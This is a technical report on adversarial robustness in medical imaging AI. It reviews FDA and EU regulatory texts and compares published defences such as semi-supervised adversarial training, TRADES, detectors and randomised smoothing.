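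The EU AI Act, a separate law that covers AI in many industries, has a provision similar to a PCCP. If a high-risk AI system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a substantial modification. A one-off adversarial retraining may fit this provision less well than it fits a PCCP, because the product isn't learning continuously.

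### What a 510(k) applicant has to prove

A new 510(k) device has to be substantially equivalent to its predicate. According to FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, an AI device can be substantially equivalent to a predicate without AI if it has the same intended use, raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and meets the other legal requirements.

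In the same draft, FDA recommends that companies validate the model on independent data and set their criteria for success in advance. It also recommends that they justify the number of patients and report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, hospital and equipment, such as the brand of camera. For imaging software that supports a doctor's decision, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares doctors' performance with and without the software.

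A small loss of sensitivity can decide whether a company meets such a criterion. Suppose that it tests its model on 300 patients with cancer and has to show that sensitivity is above 85%, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. With a measured sensitivity p, that lower end is approximately

$$p - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{300}}$$

To keep this figure above 0.85, the model has to find at least 266 of the 300 cancers. An ordinary model with a true sensitivity of 91% would succeed about 93% of the time. If adversarial training lowered the true sensitivity to 88%, the chance of success would fall to about 40%, even though 88% is still above the required 85%. The company could improve its chances by testing more patients, but that costs money.

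This test contains no altered scans, so higher robust accuracy would not help the model pass. The predicate may also be an ordinarily trained model, which lost no accuracy to adversarial training. The company could argue that the added robustness outweighs the lost accuracy, and FDA has separate guidance on weighing benefits and risks when a device's technology differs from its predicate's. But the company would be asking FDA to accept a measurable increase in missed cancers in return for protection against attacks that no hospital is known to have suffered.

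The loss may matter less in a reader study. If radiologists find most of the cancers that the software misses, a three-point fall in its sensitivity could cause a much smaller fall in theirs. For software that works without a doctor, FDA may emphasize the model's performance alone more, so the full loss would matter.

FDA does say that companies should test a model's robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use" when the risk justifies it. Those changes clearly include a new scanner or a noisy image, but a company could argue that they exclude adversarial attacks because nobody has documented one in clinical use. That argument is harder to defend because FDA lists such attacks as a threat elsewhere in the same draft.

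### The draft's wording on adversarial training

The cybersecurity section of the draft is the best evidence that regulators consider robustness. FDA names seven AI risks there, including "model evasion", in which an attacker creates or modifies an input so that the model misclassifies it. Adversarial examples are one form of model evasion.

Under a heading for example approaches, FDA guidance advises companies to "consider adversarial training to enhance model robustness" and to check strictly that inputs conform to expected patterns. In the introduction, FDA says that even the word "should" in its guidance means a suggestion or recommendation, not a requirement. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, states that "FDA recommends adversarial training", along with measures such as data validation, access controls and input verification.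 This is broadly right but makes the recommendation sound firmer than it is.

Hogan Lovells also leaves out FDA's warning that adversarial training may reduce accuracy. FDA tells companies that use the method to explain in their submission how they manage this trade-off. The cybersecurity section has no matching request for companies that decide against the method, although their risk assessment would still have to address the relevant threats. A company that wants a simple submission might therefore prefer another safeguard.

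The draft also lists adversarial training as a possible response to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. The standard method isn't designed for that. If an attacker has labelled a scan showing cancer as healthy, the altered copies of that scan will carry the wrong label too.

The tests in the cybersecurity section are another weakness. FDA recommends at least two:

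- Fuzz testing, which feeds malformed inputs to the software to see whether it fails.
- Penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the system.

An adversarial example is usually a valid image file, so ordinary fuzz testing is unlikely to find one. A penetration tester could attack the model with PGD, but FDA doesn't ask for this in the section. A company could do both fuzz and penetration testing without measuring robust accuracy, and FDA doesn't suggest a perturbation budget or minimum score.

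A robust product would also get little public recognition. FDA's recommendations for the public summary include the class of model, the training and validation data, the statistical confidence of the results and the plan for updates, but not robust accuracy or the use of adversarial training. Hospitals comparing the robustness of two products would have to ask the manufacturers, and a company that had made its product robust would have to advertise that separately.

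### Whether the draft is final

The draft appears not to be final as of early December 2026. FDA issued it on January 7, 2025, and the notice in the Federal Register (2025) described it as neither final nor "for implementation at this time". Comments were due by April 7, 2025.

FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* initially put the final version of the guidance on the B-list, which contains documents that the agency will publish if it has the resources. Michelle Tarver, the director of FDA's device centre, said that the centre planned to finalise it, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on October 2 that it is now among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The wording on adversarial training could still change.

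Even a draft can affect what companies do, because they can learn from it what reviewers may ask. Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices since the draft appeared. Some questions concerned products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm's lawyers deal with submissions, so their report is useful evidence, but they also sell advice on submissions and give no numbers. The sample questions they describe concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data, not adversarial examples.

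### Other guidance and the EU AI Act

FDA also has general cybersecurity guidance for medical devices, which it reissued in February 2026. The AI draft builds on the 2023 edition, which set five objectives: authenticity (including integrity), authorisation, availability, confidentiality, and secure and timely updates. A manufacturer can pursue most of these with encryption, passwords, digital signatures and patches. Integrity is the objective most relevant to adversarial examples, and signatures can protect it without retraining the model.

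Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the binding law behind this guidance, requires manufacturers of "cyber devices" to plan for vulnerabilities and keep the devices secure. Cyber devices are broadly those with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack. The law doesn't prescribe how to train models.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices, covers the subject in more detail in its report CR515:2025. Hogan Lovells says the report lists 15 threats to machine-learning devices, including "adversarial evasion", meaning crafted inputs that cause wrong classifications. The report supplements an existing AAMI standard on security risk management with advice on assessing how each threat could affect patients. FDA has recognised CR515, so manufacturers can refer to it in their submissions,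 but they don't have to follow it.

The EU AI Act goes further, requiring in Article 15 that high-risk AI systems have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, companies must take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail, and the article names adversarial examples. These measures can prevent attacks, detect them or respond to them, so a company might comply by using an attack detector or strict checks on incoming files instead of adversarial training. A company must also state its system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so it still has some incentive not to give up clean accuracy.

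Article 15 will cover most diagnostic imaging software, because the Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess the device. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for AI in medical devices until August 2, 2028.

The table shows which texts bind manufacturers.

| Text | Binding? | What it means for adversarial training |
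|---|---|---|
| US regulation on changes to 510(k) devices | Yes | Retraining a cleared model may require a new clearance |
| Section 524B, on cyber devices | Yes | Requires security but no particular training method |
| FDA guidance on software changes, 2017 | No | Makes security changes outside the model easier than retraining |
| FDA guidance on PCCPs, August 2025 | No | Offers a way to retrain without another submission |
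| FDA general cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | No | Concerns the security of the whole device |
| FDA draft on AI devices, January 2025 | No, and still a draft | Suggests considering the method |
| AAMI CR515:2025 | No | Lists adversarial evasion as a threat |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | The notified body may have to assess a retrained model |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for medical devices from August 2, 2028 | Requires measures against adversarial examples where appropriate |

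In the US, a binding rule can make retraining costly, but the text that suggests adversarial training is nonbinding. This imbalance supports the view that regulation discourages adversarial training for products already on sale. The imbalance will be weaker in Europe after August 2028, when companies will have to consider adversarial examples for new products as well.

### Models that no regulator reviews

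The strongest objection to the regulatory explanation is that academic models seldom use adversarial training either. Researchers don't need a 510(k) to publish a segmentation model, and they can retrain it without anyone's approval. Yet nnU-Net's default recipe omits adversarial training, and the method seems uncommon even in papers about defending medical models. Something other than regulation must be keeping it rare in research.

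This doesn't prove that regulation has no effect on companies, but it does limit how large the effect could be. Suppose that 3% of academic models used adversarial training, and that companies would do the same if no rules applied to them. Even if regulation stopped every one of those companies, it would explain the absence of the method from only 3 products in 100. The other 97 would lack it anyway. (The 3% is only an illustration.)

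The weak point in this argument is the assumption that, without regulation, companies would use adversarial training as rarely as academics do. They might use it more often, in which case regulation could have a larger effect than the comparison suggests. Regulation may also influence academics indirectly, since those who hope to sell a model later have a reason to optimise the sensitivity and specificity that FDA will examine.

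Some academic medical centres use the models they develop in patient care. In an opinion piece covered by RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argued that Congress should create separate rules for these models, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. They could provide a better comparison than research code, because their developers also have patients to protect. If hospitals rarely used adversarial training for these models either, that would strengthen the case against the regulatory explanation.

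Laws and guidance can't show why a particular company left out adversarial training. Hogan Lovells reports that companies are often surprised by how detailed FDA's cybersecurity questions are, but that is a second-hand account of paperwork and doesn't cover decisions about training. Manufacturers that had tried adversarial training and dropped it would be a better source, because they could say whether the reason was a regulatory submission, a fall in sensitivity or a lack of interest from customers.

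## How well the proposed remedies work in tests

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of the obstacles to adversarial training. Training on unlabelled scans has made models much more robust in medical tests, though mostly against very small changes to the images or with a large loss of accuracy on clean images. Methods that preserve clean accuracy often reduce robustness somewhat, and the training method that needs the least computation can fail against stronger attacks. No remedy tested so far reliably improves performance on scans from new scanners and hospitals, which clinics encounter far more often than attacks.

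### Learning from unlabelled scans

Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, used semi-supervised adversarial training to sort retinal OCT scans into four classes. As in robust self-training, the model guesses labels for the unlabelled scans and trains adversarially on both sets. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

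where λ sets the weight of the unlabelled scans. Li and colleagues used 4,000 labelled scans, 1,000 unlabelled ones and λ = 5. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test scans. The clean figures come from subtracting the errors under attack from the paper's combined error scores.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 1.3 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Adversarial, labelled scans only | 93.3% | 42.0% |
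| Semi-supervised adversarial | 91.3% | 86.4% |

A gain of 44 points from only 1,000 extra scans is surprisingly large. Part of it may come from the high value of λ, which made altered images count for much more in training. Giving the labelled scans the same extra weight would have tested this. The protection was also limited to weak attacks, as the semi-supervised model's accuracy fell to 17.5% when Li and colleagues doubled the attack's budget to 2.6 grey levels.

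Self-supervised training goes further and uses no diagnoses while the main network learns. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues tested it in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (2025), using microscope images of brain tumours from 303 patients, cut into about 285,000 patches. Their network learns to produce similar internal values for two versions of the same patch, for patches from the same slide and for patches from the same patient. During training, PGD alters a patch to make its values less like those of the patches it should match, and the network learns to make them similar again. To diagnose a new patch, the researchers look up the most similar patches from the training patients.

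The table shows accuracy for networks trained from scratch, with a budget of 8 grey levels.

| Self-supervised training | Patches, clean | Patches, PGD | Patients, clean | Patients, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.1% | 5.5% | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| Adversarial, matching versions of one patch | 44.8% | 44.2% | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Adversarial, also matching slides and patients | 66.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 76.7% |

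Knowing which patches belong together clearly helped, but accuracy on clean images still fell a long way, from 54 of the 60 test patients with the ordinary network to 46 with the best robust one.

The accuracy figures for the robust network are probably too high, because the attack disrupted the network's internal values instead of aiming directly at a wrong diagnosis. At a budget of 4 grey levels, the network diagnosed slightly more patients correctly on altered images (78.3%) than on clean ones, which a strong attack should prevent. The final look-up also used the diagnoses of all 243 training patients, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when few patients have a diagnosis.

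### Generated scans

Generated photographs greatly improved robust models on CIFAR-10, but no one appears to have published a medical version of that experiment, which would add ordinary diffusion-made scans to the training set and then train adversarially. In the nearest experiment, Pal and colleagues retrained their X-ray classifiers on images from their own diffusion attack, and the AUC under attack was still only 0.49 to 0.60. But those images were altered copies of existing X-rays, so they added no new patients.

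*TSynD* (Niemeijer, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2024) used a simpler generator, an autoencoder, which compresses a scan into a short code and rebuilds the scan from it. The method adjusts the code to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the rebuilt scan, then trains the classifier on that scan with the original label. This resembles adversarial training, except that it changes the code instead of the pixels. The table shows accuracy with only a small share of the labelled images.

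| Images and share of labels | Clean, ordinary → *TSynD* | Attacked, ordinary → *TSynD* |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT, 1% | 59.9% → 61.4% | 5.3% → 12.8% |
| Retinal OCT, 10% | 67.5% → 66.7% | 3.3% → 42.8% |
| Organs on CT, 10% | 89.3% → 89.4% | 68.4% → 83.9% |
| Colon tissue, 10% | 77.2% → 78.5% | 21.1% → 47.8% |

The method hardly affected clean accuracy, which makes it look better than most forms of adversarial training. However, Niemeijer and colleagues tested only the one-step gradient sign attack and didn't report its budget. They also trained the autoencoder on all the images without labels, so a hospital that lacks labels could use the method only if it had enough scans. The method also takes a lot of computing, because it adjusts each code 50 or 100 times after every training step.

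Realistic generated images may not be enough. Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2022) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* that generated images improve robustness more when they are easy to tell apart. For medical segmentation, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diffusion-Based Native Adversarial Synthesis for Enhanced Medical Segmentation Generalization* that only difficult examples from the range of images the diffusion model normally produces gave consistent improvements. That study concerned performance on new scans, not resistance to attack. A developer who wants both might need two sets of generated images.

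### Starting from a robust network

A developer can also take a public network that was adversarially trained on photographs and fine-tune it on scans. The network has learned to ignore small changes before it is trained on any medical data.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks, five of them adversarially pretrained, in 1,440 training configurations with little training data. Adversarial pretraining clearly worked best when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer. When fine-tuning made 50 passes through the data and changed all layers, networks with ordinary pretraining on large labelled collections often did best. All of the fine-tuning used ten attack steps, so a robust starting point can reduce the amount of fine-tuning but not the computation needed for each training step.

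This was a general benchmark, and its results may not carry over to scans. A network that has learned to ignore changes of 4 grey levels in photographs may also ignore a lesion that faint. Repeating the mammogram experiments of Hao and colleagues with early layers from a robust network would show how much the ordinary early layers contributed to the poor results.

A popular robust network could also help attackers build a substitute for the product, as shared ImageNet pretraining did in some tests by Bortsova and colleagues.

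*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) starts from an existing diffusion model and trains a small classifier on its internal values, without full adversarial training. On photographs, this gave some robustness with little computation, but both clean and robust accuracy were lower than in the best adversarially trained networks.

### Balancing clean and robust accuracy with TRADES

Standard adversarial training measures only the loss on altered images. TRADES measures the loss on clean images and adds a penalty when the model's answer changes under attack:

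$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

Here f(x) is the set of probabilities the model gives for the clean image, f(x′) is the set for the altered image, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The developer chooses β, and a higher value puts more weight on stability.

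For example, two models could both give pneumonia a probability of 0.6 on an attacked X-ray of a patient who has it, even though one gives it a much higher probability than the other on the clean X-ray.

| Probability on clean scan | Probability under attack | CE | KL | Loss with β = 1 | Loss with β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.357 | 0.022 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

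Training favours the confident model when β = 1, but favours the cautious one when β = 6 because the confident model's answer changes too much. Standard adversarial training would score the two models equally, since it uses only the 0.6.

In the retinal tests by Dong and colleagues, TRADES was 3.3 points more accurate than plain PGD training on clean images but 16.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. If every error counts equally, TRADES would make fewer errors than PGD training as long as attackers altered no more than about one scan in six. An ordinary model would make even fewer unless attackers altered more than about one in four. A different β might have given TRADES a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

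*A Guide to Robust Generalization* found TRADES better than the standard loss overall, especially for large networks. Rice and colleagues found little difference between the two on photographs once they stopped PGD training early. The advantage of TRADES therefore seems to depend on the network and on how carefully the developer trains the alternative.

### Combining adversarial training with augmentation

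The method that Martínez-Martínez and colleagues proposed in 2025, robust training with data augmentation (RTDA), uses three versions of each scan: the original, a copy with ordinary augmentation such as a change in contrast, and an adversarial copy. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{RTDA}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f(x), f(g(x)), f(x')\big)$$

where g(x) is the augmented copy. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the model gives the same probabilities for all three versions. The model therefore has to classify the attacked scan correctly and also give consistent answers.

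The results varied by type of scan. On chest X-rays, RTDA kept its clean accuracy, and standard adversarial training was only 3 to 5 points more robust at large attack budgets. On mammograms, RTDA improved clean accuracy and was the most robust method at all but the largest budgets. On lung ultrasound, it lost some clean accuracy and was never more robust than standard adversarial training, but its accuracy stayed above 70% under the strongest attack, while that of an earlier method combining the same techniques fell to about 30%.

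RTDA's main advantage was on scans with altered contrast, where its probabilities were much more reliable than those of models given ordinary training or standard adversarial training. But RTDA's training included the same kind of change, so the test doesn't show whether it would work on images from an unfamiliar scanner. On X-rays and mammograms with altered contrast, training on contrast changes alone worked better than RTDA.

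The method also slows training. With seven PGD steps and three versions of each scan, it takes nearly eight times as much computing as ordinary training, while plain PGD training with seven steps takes 5.7 times as much.

### One-step training

Training with the one-step gradient sign attack takes about 1.7 times as much computing as ordinary training. This is less than PGD requires, but a one-step attack tests only one perturbation within the allowed range.

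Suppose an attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 grey levels. The one-step attack always moves the full 4, so training lowers the loss at that distance. The loss might still peak at 2 levels, which the one-step attack misses and PGD can find. Training may even encourage such peaks, because the network can reduce its loss by making the one-step attack point in a harmless direction. The network can then suddenly lose its resistance to PGD, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

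Li and colleagues' labelled-only model, which they trained on one-step examples, shows a similar weakness. It did well against one-step attacks but classified only 42% of scans correctly under PGD. They blamed the shortage of labels. Their semi-supervised model partly supports this explanation, since it also trained on one-step examples and reached 86.4%. But they didn't train a model on PGD examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having few labels from the effect of one-step training.

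A developer can catch the failure by running PGD on a few hundred held-out scans after each pass through the training data. This takes little compute because the attack runs only on those scans.

### Transformers and other resistant designs

A developer could skip adversarial training if some kinds of network resisted attack without it. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared a convolutional ResNet with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They trained both to recognise three types of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients and tested them on 249 patients from another hospital. The table shows the AUC under PGD, with budgets in grey levels.

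| Model and training | Clean | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

The ordinary transformer was much more robust than the ordinary ResNet. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that the transformer's loss changed less steeply around each image. A larger convolutional network with more pretraining did not match the transformer's robustness, so size and pretraining alone probably don't explain the difference. The researchers concluded that large-scale use of AI in pathology should rely on transformers.

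Their own results support adversarial training instead. The adversarially trained ResNet had the highest AUC under every attack in the table, and its AUC on clean slides fell by only 0.006. Dual batch normalisation added no further robustness. On a harder task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, adversarial training lowered the ResNet's AUC on clean slides from 0.782 to 0.754 but raised its AUC under the strongest of these attacks from 0.000 to 0.595.

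All of these budgets are below half a grey level. With a budget of about 26 grey levels, PGD fooled the ordinary transformer on 60.9% of image tiles and the ordinary ResNet on 64.0%, so the transformer's advantage nearly vanished. In a blinded test, observers on average noticed the changes only at about 33 grey levels for the transformer and 48 for the ResNet, so an attacker could defeat both networks without most people noticing.

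Newer and much larger transformers have failed too. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports testing seven large pathology models with a single noise pattern, apparently limited to 20 grey levels. The researchers computed the pattern on one model and added it to every image. On a collection of tumour images not used to make the pattern, accuracy dropped by 16.1 to 51.6 points. The pattern also worked on two convolutional networks, lowering one's accuracy on the same collection from 87.2% to 57.5%.

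Small transformers for small datasets have done no better. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested ZACH-ViT, a compact transformer that doesn't record where each patch lies in the image. They trained it and three other compact networks on seven public collections, with only 50 images per class. The table compares ZACH-ViT's AUC scores for pneumonia on chest X-rays with those of ABMIL, which resisted PGD best overall.

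| Test images | ZACH-ViT | ABMIL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.813 | 0.804 |
| Blur, noise and similar faults | 0.775 | 0.753 |
| One-step attack | 0.282 | 0.316 |
| PGD | 0.231 | 0.309 |

The attack rows average over budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. Across all seven collections, ZACH-ViT kept 92% of its clean performance on faulty images but only 18% under PGD. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero acknowledge that design alone doesn't solve the problem and that robustness to attack needs its own methods. They didn't combine ZACH-ViT with adversarial training, so their tests don't show whether adversarial training can work with 50 images per class.

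### Detectors and denoisers

Ma and colleagues trained their detectors on examples of attacks, but Li and colleagues built one that can be trained on clean scans alone. It learns which internal values the diagnostic model normally produces for each class, and rejects a scan whose values fall too far outside that range.

The whole system's score is the total number of wrong diagnoses on clean scans, clean scans rejected by mistake, and altered scans that got past the detector and fooled the model. The table shows the semi-supervised model's failures in a test with 1,000 clean scans and 1,000 altered ones.

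| PGD budget | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 grey levels | 223 | 215 |
| 2.6 grey levels | 912 | 450 |

The detector made little difference at the smaller budget, because the model already resisted most of those attacks. At the larger budget it halved the failures, which is useful, but 450 remained. The scoring also counts a rejected clean scan as equally harmful to a missed disease. A hospital would probably consider the missed disease worse, since a radiologist can read a rejected scan.

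A denoiser is instead designed to repair the scan before the classifier makes a diagnosis. Developers usually train it on pairs of clean and noisy images so that it learns to rebuild the clean version. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes a design that builds this step into the classifier. A denoiser that removes faint patterns may also remove faint signs of disease. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues point out that neither detection nor denoising protects the model against changes they miss.

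### Attackers who know about the defence

A test against an attacker who ignores the defence can make it look much stronger than it is. The detector of Li and colleagues gives each scan a score for how unusual its internal values are. An attacker who knows this can look for a change δ that makes the diagnosis wrong and also keeps that score low:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta, y) - c\,S(x+\delta)$$

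S is the detector's score, and c is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. The attacker can still use PGD, because the score changes smoothly with the pixels. If the attack fools the model as often as before and always evades the detector, the 450 failures in the table rise back to at least 912. The detector might then do harm overall, since it would still reject some clean scans. Evading the detector would probably weaken the attack on the diagnosis somewhat, but we would need a test to measure by how much.

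Denoisers have the same problem. The attacker can treat the denoiser and the classifier as one network and compute the gradient through both. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws of the noise.

A standard set of attacks isn't enough to test these defences. AutoAttack, for example, targets a classifier and doesn't account for a separate detector, so the tester has to design an attack for each defence. Adversarial training is easier to test because the defence is in the model's parameters, which a white-box attack already uses. Even so, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero warn that their own ten-step PGD tests provide little evidence of robustness to stronger or adaptive attacks.

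### A guarantee from randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids part of this problem, because it can prove that no attack within a certain distance will change the answer, whatever the attacker knows. The model classifies many copies of a scan, each with different random noise, and the most common answer wins. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies gets the winning answer, that answer is guaranteed for every change smaller than

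$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. R limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The formula comes from the worst case, a classifier whose boundary between "sick" and "healthy" is flat. Moving the scan a distance r straight towards that boundary reduces the share of copies on the correct side from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Most copies stay on the correct side as long as r is less than R.

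Suppose that a hospital makes 1,000 noisy copies of a 224 × 224 X-ray with brightness from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, and that the model finds pneumonia in 990 of them. Allowing for chance, the hospital can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 97.6%. Then

$$R = 0.25 \times 1.977 \approx 0.49$$

If an attacker changes every pixel by the same amount δ, the total change is 224δ, so the guarantee holds up to δ = 0.49/224 ≈ 0.0022, or a little over half a grey level. If the attacker changes only 100 pixels, the guarantee holds up to about 12.6 grey levels per pixel.

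This guarantee is small for the amount of noise it requires. A σ of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, which could easily hide a small nodule, so the model would have to learn to diagnose very noisy scans. Even if the model gave the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies, the guarantee for a change to every pixel would rise only to about 0.7 grey levels. The guarantee also means only that the answer won't change within that limit, and the answer may be wrong to begin with.

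Smoothing moves much of the computing from training to use. One X-ray takes 1,000 passes through the network, and a pathology slide with 20,000 tissue tiles would take 20 million.

MedRDF, the framework that protects an existing model without retraining it, similarly takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each scan. It also reports a measure of confidence, and it was tested on COVID-19 and skin images. This avoids adversarial training, but a model that has never trained on noisy scans may misread the copies. The majority vote also gives no guarantee unless someone estimates p and calculates the distance.

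### Whether robustness helps at another hospital

Adversarial training would be much more attractive to developers if it also helped with distribution shift. *Improving Robustness and Reliability in Medical Image Classification with Latent-Guided Diffusion* (2023) describes an attack as formally a kind of distribution shift, because the images change while the correct diagnoses stay the same. But the size of the change can be very different. If a new X-ray machine makes every image 10% brighter, a pixel with a value of 200 rises to 220. That 20-level increase is well outside the range of 1 to 8 grey levels used in most adversarial training.

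The medical evidence is mixed. Standard adversarial training helped Mouton and colleagues' models on images with artificial blur and noise, but it brought no such gain on scans with altered contrast or in Han and colleagues' external X-ray test.

A model's resistance to artificial faults may not predict how well it will do at a new hospital. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a study of networks trained from scratch that found only a weak relationship between the two, and later work that found a stronger one when the tests covered many different faults.

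Some methods designed for distribution shift may also help against attacks. *MorphGen* (2025) trains a tissue classifier to focus on the shape of cells so that it works on slides from other sources. Its method was also the most accurate of those compared under three strengths of PGD attack. If that holds more widely, developers could work on distribution shift, the more common problem, and gain some resistance to attacks. However, a model that scores higher than others may still be unsafe.

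Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that clinics should care less about the worst possible change than about how often ordinary changes cause mistakes. They measure

$$R(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

which is the chance that the model is right when δ is a random change of a realistic kind. On colon tissue, a ResNet-18 was right on 90.7% of clean images. Its average R was 62.8% and 76.8% for two kinds of brightness change, and only 40.2% for motion blur. A ResNet-50 with better clean accuracy scored 40.7% on motion blur, so a more accurate model wasn't noticeably safer.

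Measuring how often a model stays correct after random image changes is useful to a hospital worried about poor images, but it is a poor guide to how the model would handle an attack. A model can be right after 999 of 1,000 random changes and still fail on the one an attacker would choose. A developer concerned about both poor images and attacks needs to report this measure and robust accuracy.

Medical papers sometimes use "adversarial" to mean something other than images altered to fool a model. *Adversarial robustness improvement for X-ray bone segmentation using synthetic data* reports that adding artificial X-rays made from CT scans gave better and more consistent outlines of bones. In that paper, "adversarial" seems to describe patients in awkward positions.

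### Shared tests and reporting

Researchers who work on photographs can compare their models on RobustBench, as Wang and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. This public ranking fixes the datasets and the limits on how much an attack can change an image, whereas medical researchers mostly choose their own.

*MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) introduces a benchmark that simulates realistic image faults in 12 medical datasets from nine kinds of imaging. Its software also lets developers add the same faults to their training images, but a model trained this way will get a score that overstates how well it handles other faults. The benchmark doesn't measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

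Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero suggest their own test procedure as a template. It measures performance on clean images, then under five kinds of image fault at three levels of severity, then under one-step and PGD attacks at four budgets. Reporting these results separately is useful because the network that did best on faulty images wasn't the one that did best under PGD. The procedure would need stronger attacks to show that a model is robust.

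A shared medical test would also need to limit how much an attack can alter a scan, with a limit suited to each kind of scan. Because saving a scan can erase very small changes, testers should save each altered scan in the format the product normally receives and reload it before measuring accuracy.

The broadest proposal is FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare published in the *BMJ* in 2025. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, 117 experts from 50 countries agreed on six principles, including robustness, and thirty best practices covering the whole life of an AI product. The practices include checking the quality of inputs and outputs and regularly auditing the product for declining performance.

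*Applying AI to Structured Real-World Data for Pharmacovigilance Purposes* describes FUTURE-AI's robustness advice as including identifying how data may vary. For imaging, *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* emphasises differences between scanners, settings and patients. It also notes that FUTURE-AI isn't a reporting guideline, so it doesn't give researchers a standard format for their results. A developer could follow this advice and test a model thoroughly on new scanners without running an adversarial attack on it. Journals that want papers to report robust accuracy would have to ask for it separately, along with the attack used, its perturbation budget and the same model's clean accuracy.
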